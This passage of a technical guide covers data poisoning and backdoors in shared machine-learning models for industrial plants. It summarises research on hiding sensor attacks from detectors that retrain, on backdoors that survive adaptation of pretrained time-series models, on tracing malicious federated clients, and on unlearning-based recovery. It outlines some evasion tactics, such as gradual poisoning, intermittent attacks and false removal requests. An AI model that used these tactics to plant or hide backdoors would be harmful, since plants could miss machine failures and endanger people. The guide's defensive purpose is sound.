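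The other limits make the results look too favourable. The researchers set each alarm threshold using clean, labelled examples of attacks, which a vendor seldom has. The added noise was only 15 per cent of each signal's normal variation, so its small effect is weak evidence that the detectors would withstand deliberately falsified readings. The researchers also did not design attacks against particular detectors. They cite Rubinstein and colleagues, who distorted PCA-based detectors by poisoning them, so PCA's stability here may not hold against a skilled intruder.

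#### Detectors that retrain on recent data

Many vendors retrain their detectors as conditions change, often using only records that raised no alarm. Kravchik and colleagues showed that an intruder who controls one sensor can get around this filter by shifting that sensor's readings gradually, so that each false sequence looks normal to the current detector. After each retraining, the detector accepts a slightly larger shift.

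The researchers tried to hide seven attacks on SWaT's water tanks, such as reporting a low level so that the tank overflows. They hid all seven when the detector, an autoencoder, examined two readings at a time. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had concluded in *Can't Boil This Frog* that such detectors resist poisoning better than image or malware classifiers. The later results partly support this conclusion, because the intruder often needed more false data than the original training set contained.

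Three changes made the attack harder:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** The researchers could reduce the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data.
- **Longer sequences.** With a threshold of 0.1, one of the tank attacks succeeded against sequences of two readings but failed against sequences of ten or more. Longer sequences reduced the detector's F1 score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
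- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** On artificial signals, hiding a shift of 0.5 took eight false sequences against one detector and five against the other, but 62 when either could raise the alarm.

Kravchik and colleagues assumed an intruder who knew everything about the detector. They also used recorded data, so they did not observe how the plant would respond when its controllers acted on the false readings. Operators might notice the disturbance long before the poisoning was complete.

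#### What carries over to many plants

Both studies trained and tested detectors at a single plant, so neither measured whether false records from one plant affect another. One site could supply the amounts of contamination they tested. With ten equal plants, 1 per cent of the pooled records is only 10 per cent of one site's records, and a cap on that site's weight would not prevent this contamination.

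It is less certain that an attack recorded at plant A would resemble the same attack at plant B. Detectors based on close neighbours may do better than they did at SWaT if the plants' equipment differs, but the danger is probably similar if the plants are near copies. Normalising each site's readings separately could make the plants' attacks look more alike, though it is still the right protection against false constants.

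Records from nine honest plants should also slow a gradual shift, provided they show normal operation in the same conditions. A vendor that retrains every month should compare each new detector with a fixed early version, using the same recorded attacks and faults each time. A comparison with only last month's version could miss a change that builds up slowly.

### Pretrained models adapted at each plant

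A site needs fewer records of its own if it starts from a pretrained time-series model, which could make voting by site models more practical. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if each model learns from as few examples as possible. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture and doesn't cover a fault already present in the pretrained model.

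Such a fault could affect every plant at once. If ten site models start from the same poisoned network, all ten may vote for the same wrong answer when the trigger appears. The margin formula still applies if the vendor counts pretrained networks as well as sites. A vote that would have been 10 to 0 is still correct if four models are wrong, so no more than four of the ten should share a starting network. The vendor therefore needs at least three networks from independent developers, trained on different data.

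Some evidence suggests that backdoors in time-series models survive adaptation. *BadTime* (2025) describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that planted backdoors in pretrained time-series classifiers. The attack carried over to the tasks users adapted the classifiers for. *Mind the Intention* (2026) also reports that BackTransfer succeeded against pretrained classifiers. Neither paper's account concerns industrial plants, and *Mind the Intention* leaves out time-series models based on large language models.

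Research on forecasting models is newer. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), the first backdoor attack on them, BackTime, appeared in 2024 and poisons the training data. *TimeGuard* proposes a defence that acts during training, so it is more useful to the developer of a pretrained model than to a plant that receives the finished model.

How well a backdoor survives probably depends on how much of the network the plant retrains. If the plant trains only a small final layer, the rest of the network stays as the developer supplied it. Retraining every layer may weaken the backdoor, but perhaps only slowly, as Souly and colleagues found with one of their language-model backdoors.

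Engineers who want to use a pretrained model at their plant should ask the developer where the training data came from and who could alter it. They can also train a small model from scratch on the plant's own records and run it alongside the adapted pretrained model. The small model will be less accurate, but it can't inherit a backdoor from the pretrained model, so an engineer should investigate when it reports a serious fault that the adapted model misses.

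## Release the model to plants, and withdraw it if it is poisoned

A poisoned model does harm only at plants that install and rely on it, so each plant can protect itself even if the vendor's tests miss the poisoning, as long as it checks every version it receives and can run without the shared model.

### Check each version before relying on it

CISA advises operators to test an AI system first on test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in the working plant. It also recommends having people attack the system on purpose, but it doesn't describe tests that would reveal a poisoned model. A plant that receives the model can run four checks of its own.

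**Private records.** The plant tests the new version on its own machine records that have never left the site. In a federation, the plant must also have kept these records out of its own training. An intruder who has seen the vendor's test set can adjust the poisoning until the model passes, but can't do this with records held only at another plant. The check catches a version that doesn't fit the plant's equipment, or that misses a fault the old version recognised. It doesn't reveal a backdoor, and it is weak if the plant has few failures on record. A version that misses one failure in five still has an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten failures in a small test set.

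**Altered fault cases.** Engineers look for a backdoor by changing the readings in recorded failures that the model recognises and checking whether the warning disappears. Mitra and colleagues' engine model uses 17 sensors, so trying 20 values of each sensor on ten recorded failures takes 3,400 runs. Trying every pair of sensors takes 544,000, which is still practical for such a small model. Their trigger was a false reading from one temperature sensor, so the single-sensor search would have exposed it if one of the values tried was close enough to that reading.

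A warning can also disappear when the model isn't poisoned, because the altered sensor may provide the main evidence of the fault. Engineers should therefore concentrate on cases where altering the sensor changes the new version's output but not the output of the old version or a locally trained model. This search would probably miss a trigger that combines many sensors or unfolds over time.

The new version runs beside the old one for some weeks. Both receive the same live readings, but only the old version's alarms reach the operators. Engineers investigate every disagreement between the two. This catches changes in behaviour under current conditions, including conditions missing from the test records. It can't reveal a fault that both versions share, so it is useful to compare them with a local model that has never taken in shared parameters.

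**The vendor then tries the version at a few plants** before releasing it to the rest. Suppose each of ten plants has two failures a year that the model should catch, and the trial covers two plants for three months. The trial will include one failure on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none. It can reveal crashes, floods of false alarms and badly fitting thresholds, but it provides little evidence about missed failures.

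The trial provides even less evidence about backdoors. If the intruder has to supply the trigger, they can wait until every plant has installed the model, so even a long trial would not reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is an operating condition that plants enter 5 per cent of the time, the trial has about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure under that condition. After full release, the ten plants would have about one such failure a year.

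### Limit what a bad version can do

Since no check can rule out a backdoor, a plant should plan for the day when the model stays silent about a failing machine.

The best protection is an alarm or safety system that doesn't use the model. A fixed vibration limit that shuts down a pump will usually act later than a good predictive model, but poisoning can't change it. The limit needs its own sensor, because if an intruder triggers the backdoor by falsifying an instrument's readings, any alarm that uses the same instrument may fail too.

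Human approval gives only limited protection. An operator can reject a dangerous set point, but a masked fault produces no recommendation to reject. When the US intelligence agency NSA (2025) announced the guidance, it listed a human in the loop for critical decisions among the main safeguards. CISA's worked example, a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, includes only one risk, that the plant might replace equipment too early. A failure-masking backdoor causes the opposite error, in which the plant replaces equipment too late.

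Limiting the model's authority reduces the harm from both errors. If a plant normally inspects a gearbox every 4,000 running hours, for example, it can let the model bring an inspection forward by any amount but postpone it to 5,000 hours at most. A false "healthy" result then delays the inspection by no more than 1,000 hours. For set points, the control system can enforce an allowed range and a maximum rate of change, whatever the model recommends. An intruder can still waste energy or spoil product within those limits.

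The plant also needs a way to run without the model. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for instance when the model's performance drops too far. A backdoored model stays above any such threshold until someone uses the trigger, so operators must also be able to switch it off by hand as soon as they receive a warning. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, which is a good reason to practise switching to the other systems during normal operation.

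A local model is a better fallback than fixed alarms alone, and it may be almost as accurate as the shared model. Mitra and colleagues concluded that averaging the updates of four honest engine operators gave almost no improvement over each operator training alone. The plant has to keep the local model up to date, because a model fitted to last year's feed or instruments may not work when it is needed.

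When a plant suspects that a version is poisoned, it should act in this order:

1. Switch to the local model and the fixed alarms.
2. Stop installing new versions and stop contributing records or updates.
3. Save the suspect version, its logs, and the readings from any failure it missed.
4. Inspect machines that the version recently judged healthy, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.
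5. Tell the vendor, which should warn the other plants without waiting for proof.

The fourth step is easy to forget. Withdrawing the model doesn't correct the decisions that people have already made on its advice.

### Trace the source

When the model misses a failure, investigators have an input that it gets wrong. If the records are pooled, the vendor can run that input through its leave-one-site-out models. The one trained without the responsible site's data should detect the failure.

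For federated learning, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method that uses logged updates. Let $x$ be the readings from the missed failure and $y$ the wrong answer, "healthy". The loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ falls as a model with parameters $w$ becomes more confident in that wrong answer. Each client $i$ gets an influence score

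$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}\delta_{i,t} ,$$

where the sum covers the rounds that the server logged, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\delta_{i,t}$ is the client's update. Suppose that raising one parameter by 1 would lower the loss by 0.5. With a step size of 1, a client whose update raises that parameter by 0.2 gets 0.1 added to its score.

An honest client can also score highly. If most of its records are labelled "healthy", its updates push the model towards that answer on every input. This is true of most plants, because their machines are usually healthy. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a comparison score $s'_i$ in the same way, using an input unrelated to the attack. The following scores are invented for illustration.

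| Plant | Influence score $s$ | Comparison score $s'$ | Ratio $s'/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest, mostly healthy records | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| B, honest, many recorded failures | −1 | 1 | Not a suspect |
| C, compromised | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

Plants A and C are suspects because their influence scores are positive. Their combined ratio is (8 + 3)/(4 + 9) = 0.85. The method flags C because its ratio is below 0.85, and clears A because its ratio is above it.

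In most of their tests, Jia and colleagues used 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious. For one backdoor in a photograph classifier, their method correctly classified every client as malicious or honest, whereas the influence score alone wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients. Across 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the method wrongly flagged at most 3.8 per cent of honest clients. They compared it with a detector that looks for inconsistent updates during training, which failed in most cases. That detector can't recognise a client that trains normally on false data.

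#### Why the evidence may be weak

An error rate of 3.8 per cent matters more when an accusation can end a plant's membership. If each of nine honest plants independently had that chance of being falsely accused, at least one would be accused in 29 per cent of investigations.

The small number of plants causes another problem. The method sorts clients into clusters before it compares ratios, and one compromised plant can't form a cluster by itself. The method treats that plant as an outlier and judges it against a threshold calculated from the clusters, but there is no threshold if no cluster has a positive average influence score. With ten plants, an engineer should read the ten pairs of scores directly.

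The missed failure may also have been an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find attackers from an input unrelated to the attack. They suggest checking whether the two scores are similar for every group of suspects, which would point to an ordinary error.

An intruder can leave less evidence by attacking less often. When malicious clients attacked in a random fifth of rounds, the method missed 35 per cent of those clients, and the backdoor still worked on 20 per cent of triggered images. Jia and colleagues consider such an attack much less effective, but a plant could not accept a one-in-five chance of missing a triggered failure.

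Even a correct trace shows only which plant's updates introduced the fault into the model. It doesn't distinguish an intruder from a mechanic who mislabelled a repair. If a plant has a high score, the vendor should examine its access logs, compare its historian with its controllers, and check its repair labels against the stores ledger. Meanwhile, the vendor can suspend the plant's updates without accusing anyone.

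Logs for a small model take little storage. At four bytes per number, storing the engine model and the updates from ten plants for all 50 rounds takes about 66 MB. Jia and colleagues needed 15 GB for one of their larger tests. The server must be able to read individual updates to log them, so this method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. The logs must also be protected from theft.

### Repair the shared model

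| Repair | What the vendor needs | Work for the remaining plants | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an older version | The date on which poisoning began | Almost none | The older version is poisoned too |
| Retrain without the site | The identity of every compromised site | A full training run | The model forgets faults that only that site recorded |
| Retrain with estimated updates | The same, plus logged models and updates | Part of a training run | Hidden attackers, or poor estimates |
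| Edit the existing model | The same, plus whatever the method requires | Often very little | Part of the backdoor remains |

#### Rollback needs a date

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every quarter, and an intruder starts falsifying one site's records on 10 March. In August, while the July version is in use, a machine fails without warning. The April version is also unsafe, even though it ran for three months without trouble, because it learned from the false records of late March. Of the three versions released so far that year, only January's is clean. If investigators can say only that the intruder arrived some time in the past year, the January version is suspect too.

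The date of the intrusion may be impossible to establish. In the Polish attacks, the intruders reset the gateways, which prevented investigators from recovering complete logs. The time stamps on the records don't establish the date either, because an intruder who arrives in March can alter the historian's readings from the previous year. A vendor with pooled records should therefore store the date on which it received each record, and keep the original copy if the site later sends a different one.

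In federated learning, too, the round in which an attack began is generally unknown, so the server may not be able to return to a clean model, as Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover*.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exact date with an estimate. Once the server knows which clients were malicious, it calculates how strongly they affected each stored model, returns to the most recent one on which their effect was below a set limit, and retrains from there. This relies on malicious clients having had little effect early in training, which may not be true if a plant was compromised from the start.

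Their server saves space by storing only the rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. A backdoor hardly changes predictions on ordinary records, so the server might discard the rounds in which it was planted. A small federation can store every round, so it has no reason to take that risk.

#### Retraining and its shortcuts

"Unlearning" means removing the influence of particular data or clients from a trained model. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) calls retraining from scratch without the removed client the "gold standard". Most researchers look for methods that take less computation. According to the survey, FedEraser, which adjusts stored updates instead of starting again, is up to four times as fast as retraining.

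FedRecover also starts from a new model and goes through the training rounds again without the malicious clients. In most rounds, the server estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w-\bar w) .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the client's logged update and $\bar w$ is the logged model from the same round. $\hat w$ is the model being rebuilt, and $H$ describes how the client's update changes when the parameters change. Suppose a plant sent an update of +0.30 when a parameter was 2.0, and earlier rounds show that its update falls by 0.4 for each unit the parameter rises. If the parameter is 1.5 in the rebuilt model in the same round, the estimated update is 0.30 − 0.4 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.50.

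Errors in these estimates build up, so the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate is unusually large. Simply replaying the logged updates produced models that did little better than guessing, because clients had calculated those updates for a different model.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both produced a model with a 7 per cent error rate and a 1 per cent attack success rate, but FedRecover saved the clients 88 per cent of the work of retraining. The theorem behind the method assumes an error curve with a single sharp minimum, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

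That saving depends on a long training run. Over 2,000 rounds, the schedule requires real updates in about 222. Over the 50 rounds of the engine federation, it requires them in 27, a saving of less than half. A complete engine run takes under seven minutes, so the shortcut would save the operators about three. A group of plants with a small model is therefore better off retraining, but this reasoning doesn't apply to large pretrained models.

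Faster methods edit the existing model. *FedCARE* (2026) reports that making an image classifier forget one class took about five minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for retraining. In the study's backdoor test, FedCARE removed the backdoor completely, but two of the three comparison methods left it working more than 25 per cent of the time.

Speed comparisons can also mislead, because several methods add work to the original training to make removal faster later. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026), which tests the removal of one client with false labels from a group of 64, counts the work of both training and unlearning.

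The vendor may be able to keep some of the removed site's records, to avoid losing faults that only that site recorded. These would be records that engineers can verify independently, such as those that match an untouched copy in the controller.

#### Attackers who remain, and false requests

Recovery research usually assumes that someone has identified the attackers. For example, *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) starts from a list of detected clients, which may be incomplete in practice.

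Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover generally did about as well as full retraining when the list missed some attackers, but those attackers weren't trying to defeat the recovery method. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to do so. The server removes 20 malicious clients from 100, but a fifth of the remaining 80 are also malicious. Whenever the server asks for real updates, these malicious clients send ones that steer the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues report that this defeats existing recovery methods, although they tested it only on handwritten digits.

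Their defence, UnlearnGuard, accepts an estimated update only if it is about as close to the client's past updates as those are to one another. Otherwise the server requests a real update from the client. The check doesn't apply to that real update, so the aggregation rule must still handle a hidden attacker. Their theorem also assumes that the server has found every malicious client. A variant compares the directions of updates, but its condition, as printed, sets an upper limit on how similar an estimate may be to past updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass.

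Attackers can also exploit the removal procedure. *FedMUA* (2025) describes how a client can use false removal requests to change the shared model's answer on a chosen input. *FedUP* (2025), which prunes the network to remove malicious influence, warns that attackers could trigger removal to make the model forget useful knowledge, or trigger it repeatedly so that training never settles. The vendor should confirm each request with a named person at the plant through a separate channel, and someone other than the requester should approve it.

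Every repaired model needs the same acceptance tests as a new one. A common test of unlearning inserts a backdoor into a model and checks whether unlearning removes it. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that backdoor features are usually unrelated to the rest of the data, so removing them doesn't show that a method works in general. A vendor rehearsing a recovery should therefore also try to remove the influence of a site that relabelled a real fault as healthy. This is probably harder, because what the model learned from that site overlaps with what it learned from honest plants.

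### Ask the vendor for the means to do this

A plant can't refuse a version, run two side by side, or investigate a missed failure unless its contract allows it. The guidance from CISA and its partners supports several of the necessary contract terms, but not all of them.

| Term | What the plant should ask for | What the December 2025 guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | An anonymous code for every contributing site, and the source of any pretrained network | A list of software components, and details of the AI model's supply chain |
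| Notice | Prompt warning of a break-in at any contributing site, before anyone has proved poisoning | Disclosure when the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice |
| Refusal | The right to keep an older version for an agreed period | Operator control over when to enable or disable AI features |
| Operation without the cloud | A local copy of the current and previous versions | Asking whether the product can run on site or without continuous internet access |
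| Evidence | Storage of old versions, and of the records or updates behind them | Logs of the AI system's inputs and outputs |
| Use of the plant's data | Limits on what the vendor may keep and share | A data policy covering location, communications, encryption and storage |

The contract's notice term needs particular care because a vendor can follow the guidance and still say nothing about a break-in at another customer. A break-in alone doesn't show that the model gives bad advice, and by the time there is evidence that it does, the other plants may have run a poisoned version for months. Customers won't want their break-ins made public, so the contract can require each site to report break-ins to the vendor, and the vendor to warn the other sites without naming the one affected.

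A plant's right to refuse a new model version works only if the vendor delivers model versions separately from security fixes. Otherwise, a plant that rejects a suspect model also leaves its gateway unpatched. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor has to keep the older version running for that customer.

The guidance doesn't mention federated learning or address training on other customers' data. Its advice on vendors concerns data leaving the plant. It notes that operators may not want a vendor to train on their operational data, which could contain intellectual property. A plant that forbids this still receives a model trained on other customers' records. The component list needn't show whose sensors supplied the training data, because CISA says the minimum contents for AI software are the same as for any other software.

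The guidance is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT rather than industrial control. For advice on protecting training data, it refers readers to *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and partner agencies published in May 2025. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks defines data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors, so both parties can use the same definitions when drafting.

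Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pretrained components. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but a model that only advises on maintenance will often fall outside the category. The EU has changed the Act's timetable, so a buyer should check when the duty starts for its type of system. A plant that wants protection from poisoning before then, or for a model outside the category, has to write it into the contract.
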